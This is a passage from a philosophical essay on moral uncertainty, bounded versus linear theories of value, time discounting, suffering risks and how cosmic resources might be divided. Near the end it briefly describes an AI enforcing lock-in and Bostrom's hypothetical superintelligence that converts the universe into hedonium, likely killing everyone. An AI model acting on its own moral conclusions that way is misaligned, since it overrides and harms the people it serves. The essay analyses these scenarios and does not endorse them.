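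Such disagreement can make the target wider on the mixture than on any single theory. Suppose ten linear theories each have 10% of the credence and a different best use of resources, which is worthless on the other nine. A future that puts everything to one of these uses is worth 0.1R. If no hybrid does better, that is also the most any future can be worth, so all ten futures count as mostly great. But each has only a 10% chance of being mostly great on the correct theory. If a hybrid use achieved 90% of the possible value on all ten theories, the best feasible future would be worth 0.9R, and each of the ten specialised futures would be worth only 11% of that.

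## Time discounting and limits on adding up value

A theory can count every happy life today in full and still put a ceiling on total value. It might give later lives less weight, count exact copies of an experience only once, or limit how much small benefits to many people can add up to. Such a ceiling makes a theory easygoing only if a civilisation could get close to the ceiling with a small part of the resources it can reach.

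Finite resources also limit value, but that doesn't help, because a mostly-great future must have at least half the value of the best feasible one. If we could reach only the Milky Way, the linear theory's threshold would fall to about 10^11 solar systems, and common-sense utopia would still fall short by a factor of 100 billion. It would be mostly great only if we could reach no more than two solar systems. The expansion of space, the lifetimes of stars and the physical limits on computation also lower the best feasible value and the threshold together. A ceiling on value is physical if more resources would improve the best feasible future in proportion, and comes from the theory if they would hardly improve it.

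### Counting later welfare for less

Pure time discounting gives welfare less weight merely because it comes later. At a constant rate d, welfare t years from now has a weight of e^(−dt). At 2% a year, the weight is 0.14 after a century and two billionths after a thousand years.

Economists mostly discount for other reasons. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* gives the standard formula for the discount rate on goods as r = d + ηg, where g is the growth of consumption per person and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Only d applies to welfare itself. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change used a total rate of 1.4%, including a d of 0.1% to allow for the yearly chance of human extinction. A constant risk of extinction has the same mathematical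 effect on expected value as a discount rate, but it reduces how much people are likely to achieve without making their achievements worth less.

Suppose a civilisation spreads out from the Sun at close to the speed of light and puts every star to its best use on arrival. The settled volume grows as the cube of time, so after t years the civilisation has ct^3 solar systems, for some constant c. Its total discounted value is

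∫ c · t^3 · e^(−dt) dt = 6c/d^4, from t = 0 to infinity

The total is finite for any positive d, because exponential decay eventually outpaces any power of t. There is roughly one star per 250 cubic light-years near the Sun, so c is about 0.017. At 2% a year, the total is about 630,000, where 1 is the value of one solar system put to its best use for one year. Nine-tenths of that comes from the first 335 years. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so anything that happens there has a weight of at most e^(−50,000).

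This ceiling is far below what is reachable, but it doesn't make the theory easygoing. A civilisation that never leaves the solar system is worth 1/d, or 50, which is about one part in 12,600 of the total. Expanding at 79% of the speed of light, or setting out 35 years late, would achieve only half of the total. The theory is therefore fussy about how fast and how early a civilisation expands, rather than its final size. Common-sense utopia would be mostly great only if expansion could go no faster than about 4% of the speed of light, or couldn't begin for another 470 years.

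Discounting also doesn't account for MacAskill's intuition about gambles. At any given time the theory is still linear, so a civilisation twenty times the size of common-sense utopia over the same period is twenty times as good. So a 10% chance of that civilisation is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

### When the rate is uncertain

Even this ceiling disappears if the person gives some credence to a rate of zero. Suppose they have 99% credence in 2% a year and 1% in zero, and that the two views agree about the value of welfare today. The average weight of welfare t years from now is then

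0.99 · e^(−0.02t) + 0.01

The two terms are equal when t is ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 years. (ln(99) is 4.6, which was also the marginal crossover in solar systems at 1% credence.) After that date, the zero-rate view supplies most of the weight. The last column shows how fast the average weight is falling at each date.

| Years from now | Contribution of the 2% view | Contribution of the zero-rate view | Effective discount rate |
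|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.98% |
| 100 | 0.134 | 0.01 | 1.86% |
| 230 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.39% |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.009% |

A much lower credence in the zero rate only delays the change. With a credence of one in a million, the change comes after about 690 years, and with a credence of 10^−22, it comes after about 2,500 years.

In the example of light-speed expansion, the zero-rate view also accounts for most of the value achieved so far after about 340 years. If the civilisation eventually uses 10^22 solar systems for an average of five billion years each, the undiscounted total is 5 × 10^31. The 2% view could then outweigh the zero-rate view only if credence in a zero rate were below about 10^−26. At any higher credence, a mostly-great future again requires a large share of everything within reach.

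### Weitzman's result and its critics

The economist Martin Weitzman had found the same pattern in interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he considered how to value distant benefits when future returns on capital are unknown. His answer was to average the discount factors (the weights) rather than the rates. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. A dollar a century from now is worth 37 cents today at the first rate and a tenth of a cent at the second. The average is 18 cents, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%, well below the average rate of 4%. Over longer periods, the high-rate scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate.

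The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that a calculation in future dollars leads to the opposite conclusion. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1% and to about $1,100 at 7%. The average is about $550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%, and over longer periods this rate rises towards the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* They showed that both calculations ignore the fact that a dollar brings different amounts of welfare in different scenarios. If people plan their consumption optimally, and the calculation weights each scenario by how much welfare an extra dollar would add in it, both methods give the same rate, which falls towards the lowest possible rate over longer periods.

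Their model assumes that the true rate becomes known at once and then never changes. In practice, how much the effective rate falls depends on how long changes in interest rates last, which *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) estimates from two centuries of American data. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, but continuing disagreement about why and under exactly what conditions. Governments have acted on it despite this disagreement, and Britain and France already use declining discount rates, according to Freeman, Groom and Pizer.

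The result requires uncertainty about the discount rate to be permanent. Pure time discounting meets this condition more easily, because the correct rate for welfare, if there is one, presumably doesn't fluctuate. But Gollier's objection is harder to answer here, because Gollier and Weitzman could convert dollars into welfare, whereas this disagreement is about how much welfare itself is worth at different times.

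The calculation above assumed that the two views agree about the value of welfare today. If they agreed about welfare a thousand years from now instead, the 2% view would value today's welfare about 500 million times as highly as the zero-rate view does, and the zero-rate view would outweigh it only after 1,230 years. This is the same exchange-rate problem as before, except that the views are set to agree at a chosen date rather than a chosen size. Today is the natural choice because both views give present welfare its full weight. For the 2% view to outweigh the zero-rate view until the stars burn out, the person would have to choose a date billions of years away.

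Making the views agree about the value of welfare today can also lead to preferences that reverse over time. Suppose the person can produce either one unit of welfare in 300 years or 1.5 units in 350 years. Judged from now, the earlier benefit is worth 0.012 and the later one 0.016, so the later one is better. But someone who used the same credences in 300 years, and made the views agree about welfare at that date, would value the immediate benefit at 1 and the later one at only 0.56, and would want to reverse the decision. Permanently fixing the date at which the views agree avoids the reversal, but it is hard to see what could justify choosing one date over another.

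The person might give no credence to a rate of exactly zero. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman (2011) guesses that the right rate of pure time preference is somewhere between zero and very roughly 1% a year. He argues that far-future welfare should have the lowest possible discount rate, in this case zero, even if the probability density is zero at that point and rises only in proportion to the rate nearby.

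For instance, one distribution of that kind has an average of 2% and gives only about a one in 20,000 chance of a rate below 0.01%. The average weight after t years is then 1/(1 + t/100)^2, which is still 0.8% after a thousand years. This weight falls like 1/t^2 while settled space grows like t^3, so total value has no ceiling as long as the expansion continues. For total value to have a ceiling, the probability density would have to shrink faster than the cube of the rate as the rate approaches zero.

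Other ways of handling disagreement also lead to low long-run discount rates. Millner's *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020) shows that planners who hold different ethical views, but admit that they may change their minds, all agree about the long-run rate. Millner and Heal's *Choosing the Future* (2021) reviews several methods of combining ethical views, all of which give very low long-run rates for risk-free benefits. But even a very low rate can still matter at cosmic scale. At a constant 0.01% a year, nearly all the value of a light-speed expansion would come from our own galaxy and its immediate surroundings. For more distant regions to add much value, the effective rate has to keep falling towards zero.

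### Is later welfare worth less?

The main argument against pure discounting appeals to impartiality. Curing someone's headache seems equally good in any year, if the person and their situation are otherwise the same. Greaves lists Sidgwick, Ramsey, Pigou and many current authors among those who accept this, and describes two further arguments against pure discounting.

In one example, Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and no one else's welfare would change, so it seems better for her to live later. But at a discount rate of 2% a year, a life a century later counts for only 14% as much, so the discounted total is higher if she lives now.

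The other concerns past welfare. If earlier welfare always counts for more, a death in 1800 was about ninety times as bad as the same death today. If we discount only future welfare, people will make choices they know they will regret. For example, they would give up two units of welfare in fifty years for one unit now, knowing that in fifty years they will count welfare at both dates equally.

Defenders of a positive rate reply that morality lets people favour those close to them in time, just as it lets them favour friends and family. They also cite the sacrifices a zero rate might require. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would oblige people to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer than they are. But both arguments are mainly about what people must do. People can be free to spend their income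 on themselves even if saving it would be better, so neither argument shows that later welfare is worth less.

There is a similar weakness in the argument that democratic governments should discount future welfare because people do so in their own choices. How someone treats their own old age is poor evidence of how much the welfare of later generations matters, and those generations have no vote.

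A more technical argument for discounting is that, without it, the total value of an infinite future may not converge, so some futures have no definite value and there may be no best one. This supports only a tiny rate because, as the economist Partha Dasgupta replies in Greaves's account, any positive rate would do. A rate of 10^−100 per cent a year would give the linear theory a ceiling, but no civilisation in a universe like ours could get anywhere near it.

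So the case for a positive rate seems too weak to justify less than 1% credence in a rate of zero, let alone less than 10^−26. And if a zero rate is correct, discounting could be a very serious mistake. An essay from Forethought imagines a plan, considered in 2100, that makes the next year better by some amount but makes each of the million years from 2250 worse by half that amount. Without discounting, the losses are about 500,000 times the gain. With a 2% discount rate, they are about 1.2 times the gain. The essay says that someone who discounts at 2% would count the plan as an improvement, but that would be true only if the losses began somewhat later, for example in 2270.

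### Exact duplicates

Filling the universe with copies of one ideal arrangement of matter is pointless if exact copies add no value. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). If Unification is true, a universe full of identical blissful computers contains no more bliss than one of them.

Unification puts a ceiling on total value, because a brain or computer of limited size has only finitely many possible states, but that ceiling is probably far out of reach. If 10^22 solar systems each supported a hundred billion people for five billion years, those people would live through about 10^50 seconds of experience. If experiences could vary in 167 yes-or-no respects that made no difference to how good they were, every one of those seconds could be different. So under Unification the best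 future would need varied experiences, but a civilisation would still need an enormous number of solar systems to have a mostly-great future.

Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, torturing someone would add no pain to the world as long as an exact copy of their brain state existed somewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists already. Unification would then imply that nothing anyone does could create pain or pleasure, which seems absurd. It would also make it hard to learn from observation, because a rare mistaken reading of an instrument would count for as much as all the identical correct ones. The only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagines swapping two identical brains piece by piece and concludes that a person must have been in both places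 all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there could be two streams of experience throughout.

In an infinite universe, Unification doesn't affect how a mixture ranks options. If nothing we do can add any experience, every option is equally good on Unification as far as experience goes, so the ranking depends entirely on Duplication, however low the credence in it.

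Someone could accept that copies have separate experiences and still think that the value of a life depends on how different it is from others. Total value could then have a low ceiling if only large differences count. Suppose lives can differ in n yes-or-no respects that matter, and that each combination counts once. The 5 × 10^18 people of common-sense utopia could in principle cover every combination if n is 62 or less. If n is 136 or more, even 10^22 such civilisations couldn't cover them all. It is hard to see how anyone could establish n, so this theory's ceiling is also uncertain, and its highest plausible ceilings may contribute most of the expected value.

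### Small benefits and existing people

Many people think that no number of small benefits can outweigh a very large one. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a worker in a television station's transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks during a World Cup match, and rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast. It seems right to rescue him however many people are watching. For the same reason, it seems right to help Cowen's twenty million people before making everybody's chair slightly more comfortable.

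But these views usually allow benefits of similar size to add up, so saving two lives is better than saving one. If a flourishing life is a large benefit, a million of them can be a million times as good as one. The ceiling then applies to small benefits, such as comfortable chairs, and not to the number of flourishing lives, so the theory can still be linear in resources. It would have a relevant ceiling only if creating a life didn't count as a benefit to the person who lives it.

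Such views are also hard to include in a mixture. The objection to lexical theories applies here too, because a series of slightly smaller losses leads from deaths to headaches. Defenders can stop the series at some step or give up transitivity. If they give up transitivity, no value function represents the view, so it cannot be averaged with others.

A person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist has a relevant ceiling on total value if there is a limit to how good a life can be. About eight billion people could then come close to that limit without leaving the solar system, and common-sense utopia would be mostly great if they lived to enjoy it. But if a happy life keeps getting better in proportion to its length and resources, each of them could use more than a trillion solar systems, and the view is linear. Even with the limit, a small credence in the total view can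 outweigh the person-affecting view when the future is large enough, as in Greaves and Ord's extinction scenario.

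## When disvalue has no limit

Many people who accept a ceiling on how good an outcome can be reject a floor on how bad it can be. If they are right, a bounded theory limits only goodness, and the best possible future is a tiny fraction as good as the worst is bad. Someone certain of such a theory should probably regard humanity's survival as bad in expectation. Giving some credence to the linear theory makes this conclusion much weaker, but doesn't always remove it.

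### A hell ten times as large

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes an opposite to common-sense utopia called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is certain unless someone creates a powerful new technology. The technology might bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering starts, but otherwise it will make the infernotopia ten times as large. How likely must the painless end be for this gamble to be better than doing nothing?

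If badness has a floor, and y solar systems of hell are worth −(1 − e^(−y)), the original hell is worth −0.63 and one ten times as large is worth about −1. A 37% chance of a painless end is then enough to justify risking the larger hell instead of accepting the original. If having ten times as many victims makes a hell ten times as bad, the chance has to be 90%. MacAskill and Assadi find it at least fairly plausible that the larger hell is ten times as bad, although they don't think a wonderful society becomes anything close to ten times better when it is ten times as large. They add that, however bad a hell is, it seems one could always make it twice as bad by making it much bigger.

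In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared two other hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. The second contains nearly a million times as much suffering, and it is hard to deny that this makes it worse. But if extra suffering mattered less and less as the total grew, then past some point another person's extreme agony would be hardly bad at all. Parfit found this much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

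A floor also leads to strange gambles once the world is very bad, as Forethought points out. Suppose fifty solar systems are already hells, which puts the world within 2 × 10^−22 of the floor. If goods and bads are valued separately, filling every other reachable solar system with suffering would reduce value by less than that amount. Adding a tenth of a solar system of flourishing, worth 0.095, would more than make up for it. If value depends only on the balance of good and bad, it would be better to accept a gamble with an even chance of making the hell arbitrarily large and an even chance of adding enough good to cancel the existing suffering.

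Removing the floor is also a problem, because it makes the theory fanatical about bad outcomes. A tiny chance of an enormous hell can outweigh everything else. A person might therefore find a floor implausible and still give some credence to a theory that has one.

### Three theories at once

Suppose someone has credence p in a linear theory, q in a theory bounded only above, and the rest in a theory bounded both above and below. One unit of bad is the amount that cancels one unit of good on the linear theory, and a solar system can produce at most one unit of either. The exchange rates make all three theories agree about small amounts of good and of bad. A future with x units of good and nothing bad is then worth

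V(x) = px + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−x))

and one with y units of bad and nothing good is worth

V(−y) = −(p + q)y − (1 − p − q)(1 − e^(−y))

At cosmic scale, additional good counts at rate p, because only the linear theory still gives it significant value. Additional bad counts at rate p + q, because two of the theories put no lower limit on value. Bad therefore weighs (p + q)/p times as much as good. As the table shows, that is twice as much if each theory has a third of the credence, and fifty times as much if p is 1% and q is 49%.

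| Size (solar systems) | Value if all good | Value if all bad | Ratio of bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | −0.098 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.64 | −0.82 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.09 | −5.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.99 | −50.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | −500.5 | 46 |
| 10^22 | 10^20 | −5 × 10^21 | 50 |

At small scales this person treats happiness and suffering almost equally. The asymmetry comes from the ceiling, and it stops growing once the linear term supplies nearly all the value of good futures.

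### The odds at which survival breaks even

On the theory bounded only above, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10^22. So a chance of about 1 in 10^22 that all the accessible resources end up optimised for badness is enough to make survival worse than extinction in expectation, even if every other future is close to the ceiling. Nobody could reasonably be confident that the chance is smaller. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that, on this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. They present this as a reason to doubt that a ceiling on value can justify making the prevention of existential catastrophe the sole priority.

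This is a conclusion only about value, so someone can accept it and still hold that causing extinction would be very wrong.

Credence in the linear theory changes the odds enormously. If a is the chance of the best feasible future and h is the chance of the worst, survival breaks even when ap = h(p + q), or

h = a · p/(p + q)

This leaves out small futures such as common-sense utopia, which are worth almost nothing by comparison as long as ap is much larger than 10^−22. The next table gives the break-even value of h in two cases. In the first, every future is either the best or the worst. In the second, the best future has a 1% chance and common-sense utopia has nearly all the remaining probability.

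| Credence in the linear theory | Credence in the theory bounded only above | Break-even chance of the worst future, otherwise the best | Break-even chance with a 1% chance of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | 1 in 3 | 1 in 200 |
| 1% | 49% | 1 in 51 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One in a million | 50% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 0 | 100% | About 1 in 10^22 | About 1 in 10^22 |

The size of the universe affects only the last row. In the other rows, the best and worst futures both grow in proportion to R, so R cancels out. Even a one-in-a-million credence in the linear theory raises the break-even chance by a factor of more than 10^14. So a person who strongly favours the theory with a ceiling on value may judge survival to be good almost entirely because of a theory they think is probably false.

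But the linear theory helps only if there is a real chance of good on a cosmic scale. If survival could lead only to common-sense utopia or to the worst feasible future, the break-even chance at p = 1% and q = 49% would be about 1 in 8 × 10^21, hardly better than on the bounded theory alone. A 1 in 5,000 chance of a cosmic hell isn't obviously too high. With those credences, someone who thinks the best future is only 1% likely might reasonably be unsure whether survival is good in expectation.

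The softening also depends on the exchange rate. If the theories instead agreed about the best feasible future, the linear theory would contribute at most p to the value of any future. The theory bounded only above would still give the worst future a value of −10^22. Survival would then break even at a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10^21 when q is 49%. (The same asymmetry produced the score of −333 in Forethought's three-theory example.)

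### Joint and separate counting

Most large futures would contain both good and bad, and a bounded theory can combine them in two ways. Let g be the amount of good, b the amount of bad, and f the function that assigns value to good and levels off as the amount increases.

- **Joint counting** subtracts the bad from the good first, so the value is f(g − b).
- **Separate counting** applies the function to each and then adds, so the value is f(g) + f(−b).

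On a linear theory, the two methods give the same answer. On a bounded one, they can differ enormously:

| Future | Joint | Separate, with a floor | Separate, without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 solar systems of good, no bad | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^22 of good, one of bad | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 10^22 of good, ten of bad | 1 | 0.00005 | −9 |
| 5 × 10^21 of each, plus one of good | 0.63 | 0 | −5 × 10^21 |

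Under separate counting, one part in 10^22 of bad is enough to stop an otherwise perfect future from being mostly great. The good is already at its ceiling, so the other 10^22 flourishing solar systems can't make up for a single hellish one. For comparison, one part in 10^22 of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent. The theory is fussy because a mostly great future can be small but must be almost impossibly free of bad. Raising the ceiling would allow such a future to contain more bad, but would also make the theory more nearly linear.

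Joint counting is much more forgiving, but the last row shows what Forethought calls scale tipping. On joint counting, a future with a million galaxies of suffering and just enough flourishing elsewhere to balance it is exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes that future mostly great. It is hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much. Forethought considers separate counting more natural, and thinks the version without a floor is perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded theory.

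Parfit had already found a serious problem with a theory that limits the value of quantity within any period but sets no limit on the badness of suffering. On this theory, if every intense pain counts separately, a large enough population of excellent lives, each containing some intense suffering, is worse than ten billion people with today's average quality of life. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. Weighing the good and bad within each life first avoids it, because only lives not worth living then count as bad.

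The problem returns for whole populations. Imagine a world in which nearly everyone has a very high quality of life, but one person in every ten billion has an illness that makes life not worth living. For the quantity part of the theory, suppose that the total value of good lives in any one century is capped at the value of ten billion such lives, and that each wretched life subtracts the value of ten good ones. A single group of ten billion is very good. A billion such groups in the same century have zero total value, and every further group makes the century worse than an empty one. But if each group lived in a different century, every group would add almost its full value. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and could not believe it. The theory also implies that if every future century contained enough of these groups, it would be better if there were no future people.

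Applying a single ceiling to all of space and time would remove the difference between centuries, but Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that a good world could then become very bad merely by gaining more groups exactly like those already in it. Joint counting avoids this because adding copies never turns a positive balance negative. Parfit eventually adopted what he called the Simple View, that the combined goodness of lives worth living has no upper limit. This avoids both absurdities but, as Beard and Kaczmarek note, makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to escape.

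Credence in the linear theory also allows a mostly great future to contain more bad solar systems. Suppose a civilisation uses every reachable solar system, some for the best purpose and the rest for the worst. With p at 1% and q at 49%, its future is mostly great under joint counting if at most 25% of the solar systems are bad, the same limit as on the linear theory alone. Under separate counting, the limit is just under 1%. That is still strict, but it allows about 10^20 bad solar systems, compared with half of one on the theory bounded only above. Separate counting also makes the odds for survival worse, because suffering counts at the higher rate even in futures that are good on balance.

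### Views that give suffering priority

Some writers argue that preventing suffering on a cosmic scale should come before preventing extinction. They call risks of such suffering s-risks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones is an s-risk, though not necessarily an existential one. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, the same proportion as in Parfit's example.

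How bad this is depends on the theory. If all these lives are equally intense, the suffering cancels one part in ten billion of the happiness on the linear theory. On the mixture with p at 1% and q at 49%, it cancels five parts in a billion under separate counting, so the future is still extremely good. On the theory bounded only above, separate counting makes the future a catastrophe. The unhappy beings would outnumber everyone who ever lives in a common-sense utopia lasting five billion years by two million to one, and no amount of additional happiness could compensate.

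*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) bases the case for prioritising s-risks on three premises: we should focus on the long-term future, avoiding severe suffering or other large-scale harm has priority over goals such as a flourishing future, and the most effective way to reduce expected suffering is to prevent particularly bad outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that reducing extinction risk makes a large future more likely but often doesn't robustly improve how much happiness or suffering it will contain.

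Moral uncertainty may strengthen this case. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* argues that preventing intense suffering is an especially robust cause because it is the top priority on several plausible moral views and a high priority on many others. The mixture supports part of this argument, since every theory that sets no limit on disvalue adds to the weight of cosmic suffering. With p at 1% and q at 49%, eliminating a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst future is worth as much as raising the chance of the best one by five percentage points. This comparison doesn't show which of the two is easier to achieve.

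Suffering can also have extra weight at every scale. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, asks whether nineteen happy lives can compensate for one life of immense suffering. People who doubt it may accept a moderate asymmetric view, on which creating an unhappy life is, for example, ten times as bad as creating an equally happy one is good. On such a view, neither value nor disvalue has a limit. Rozendal therefore argues that the total view doesn't automatically dominate this view in large populations the way it dominates the theories Greaves and Ord compared.

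Here the exchange rate matters even for the first life. Rozendal describes a future with 10^21 happy lives and half as many equally unhappy ones. The total view ranks this above extinction and the asymmetric view ranks it below. With equal credence in the two, the result depends on where they agree:

- If they agree about the badness of unhappy lives, happy lives count for less on the asymmetric view. On average, bad weighs 1.8 times as much as good, and the future is slightly better than extinction.
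- If they agree about the goodness of happy lives, unhappy lives count for more on the asymmetric view. Bad then weighs 5.5 times as much as good, and the future is much worse than extinction.

The three theories in the earlier mixture don't have this problem, because they agree about small amounts of both.

### How likely are the worst futures?

The main objection to prioritising cosmic suffering is that the worst futures are very unlikely. The *Beginner's guide* accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. MacAskill and Assadi expect that some future people will try to maximise the good and that far fewer, but not zero, will try to maximise the bad. A participant in an *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with Baumann on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the disagreement is largely moral. The participant says most suffering-focused people they know accept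 that futures highly optimised for happiness have a small chance of occurring, and that this chance dominates the expected value of the future on many moral views.

But a future can contain enormous suffering without anyone wanting it. Forethought thinks that the suffering animal farming causes today may be enough to outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. That suffering is an unintended by-product of producing cheap food. Suppose p is 1%, q is 49%, and a civilisation fills the universe but achieves only a tenth of the possible good. Under separate counting, by-products amounting to 0.2% of the worst possible suffering would cancel all of that good. So the chance that someone will deliberately build a hell is only part of the risk.

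### Could pleasure match pain?

The break-even odds also assume that the worst use of a solar system is only as bad as the best use is good. In humans, terrible pain is easier to induce than rapture, but engineered minds needn't share this asymmetry. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers computing hardware optimised to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible per unit of energy. Shulman expects by default that the two amounts would be equal, by symmetry.

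Knutsson (2017) objects that it is unclear what counts as equal amounts of pleasure and pain. We couldn't say whether a joule of energy could produce more units of fear or of pride without first defining the units. One proposal defines a unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine that maximised such differences might not suffer especially severely. Even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain were equally efficient to run, hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to create. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether pleasure and suffering are symmetrical at all. If people mainly seek to satisfy needs and desires, there may be no pleasures beyond a perfectly content state to match the worst suffering.

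These objections show that symmetry is an assumption, but they don't establish how large an asymmetry to expect. Suppose the worst use of a solar system were ten times as bad as the best is good. With p at 1%, q at 49%, and the best future as the only alternative, the break-even chance of the worst future would fall from 1 in 51 to 1 in 501. To bring it near 1 in 10^22, engineered minds would have to be capable of vastly more disvalue than value.

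### What would happen without us

So far extinction has had a value of zero, which assumes that nobody else would use the resources humanity could have used. Forethought notes that even a theory with no lower limit on value might not favour extinction if aliens would probably settle our part of the universe instead, and would be more likely than humanity to create a very bad future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, likewise argue that preventing human extinction has a higher expected value because another civilisation might take over, either extraterrestrial or descended from other animals on Earth.

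The argument requires a difference between humanity and its successors. Suppose another civilisation would use half of the resources that humanity left behind. If its prospects were the same as ours with the same resources, extinction would remove half of the expected good or bad that humanity would have produced. Survival that was bad in expectation before counting the successors would still be bad, but only half as bad. If the successors' expected disvalue per solar system were three times ours, extinction would be worse than survival, because the half they used would contain one and a half times the expected disvalue of a universe settled by humans.

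*Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, argues that the value of avoiding human extinction depends on how humans would go extinct. If wild animal suffering makes the present world bad on balance, and would continue, the extinction of all life could be an improvement. Human extinction that left nature intact would not end that suffering.

Work to prevent extinction isn't necessarily bad, even if survival is worse than extinction in expectation. Rozendal points out that reducing the sources of extinction risk also prevents global catastrophes that humanity would survive, and argues that such catastrophes would probably make the long-term future worse. The more likely humanity is to survive a catastrophe from these sources, the stronger this reason is.

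## Which choices the linear term decides

Even at 1% credence, the linear theory settles choices that greatly change the expected amount of resources put to their best use, but it has hardly any influence on other choices. The bounded term of the mixture is never worth more than 0.99, so no choice between good futures can change it by more than that. With k = 1, the linear term changes by 0.01 for every solar system gained or lost in expectation. If two options differ by more than 99 expected solar systems, the one with more is better on the mixture, whatever the bounded theory implies. With 10^22 solar systems within reach, a difference of 1 in 10^20 in the chance of the best future is enough.

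### Choices on a single planet

Both theories rank the options the same way in most everyday choices, because the stakes are so small. Common-sense utopia, counted here as one unit, would contain about 5 × 10^18 lives over five billion years, so the eight billion people alive today make up less than two billionths of a unit. Over such a small range, both value functions are almost exactly straight lines. If a charity is choosing between two hospitals, and the choice affects only the patients, the same option is better on both theories. The bounded term supplies nearly all the value at stake, 97% even for a civilisation that already has a full solar system, but it doesn't change the ranking.

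The linear theory and the mixture rank options differently when a large part of a solar system is at risk. Suppose a civilisation can either have half a solar system for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 1.1 solar systems and extinction. On the linear theory, the gamble is better, with an expected value of 0.55 against 0.5 for the certain option. On the mixture, it is worse, with 0.34 against 0.39, because the bounded term dominates at this size.

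But few choices are certain to have effects this small. On the mixture, eight billion lives are worth about as much as a 2 in 10^29 change in the chance of the best future. If a person has no idea whether a choice makes that future more or less likely, the two possibilities cancel, and the choice depends on its effects on people today. But even a very slight reason to expect one effect over the other would outweigh everything the choice does on Earth. The long-term future also matters a great deal on the bounded theory. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.63 on that theory, so a one in 400 million change in the chance of extinction matters at least as much as eight billion lives.

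*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that some of what people do now, besides causing extinction, could still matter in millions of years. According to the paper, this century is at least as likely to see lock-in as extinction. Lock-in means that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. One route is artificial general intelligence (AGI), because an AI system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals hadn't changed. Another is the first division of space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them for good. Smaller events could lead to either, so a choice about one country's constitution could eventually affect galaxies. For example, a dictator might seize power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and still be in power when AGI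 arrives.

### Dividing space

When resources can be divided, a future can be close to ideal on both theories, even if the best use of space differs between them. Suppose ordinary human civilisation is what matters on the bounded theory, while the best use of matter on the linear theory is whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. Setting aside one solar system for humans reduces value on the linear theory by one part in 10^22. Setting aside the Milky Way reduces it by one part in 20 billion, although ten solar systems would be enough for a nearly ideal future on the bounded theory.

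Nick Bostrom suggested a division like this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom 2014). He considered a superintelligent AI that works out what is morally right and does it. If maximising pleasure were right, the AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to maximise pleasure, and everyone alive would probably die. Bostrom was inclined to prefer that the AI convert only the other galaxies and leave the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and other animals. This would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the total pleasure.

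*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, quantifies a similar split, between humans and digital minds that could get far more wellbeing from the same resources. For a total utilitarian, giving the digital minds 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01% is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds all of it. From an ordinary human point of view, the same split may be more than 90% as good as humans getting everything, since 0.01% of the reachable universe is about two million galaxies.

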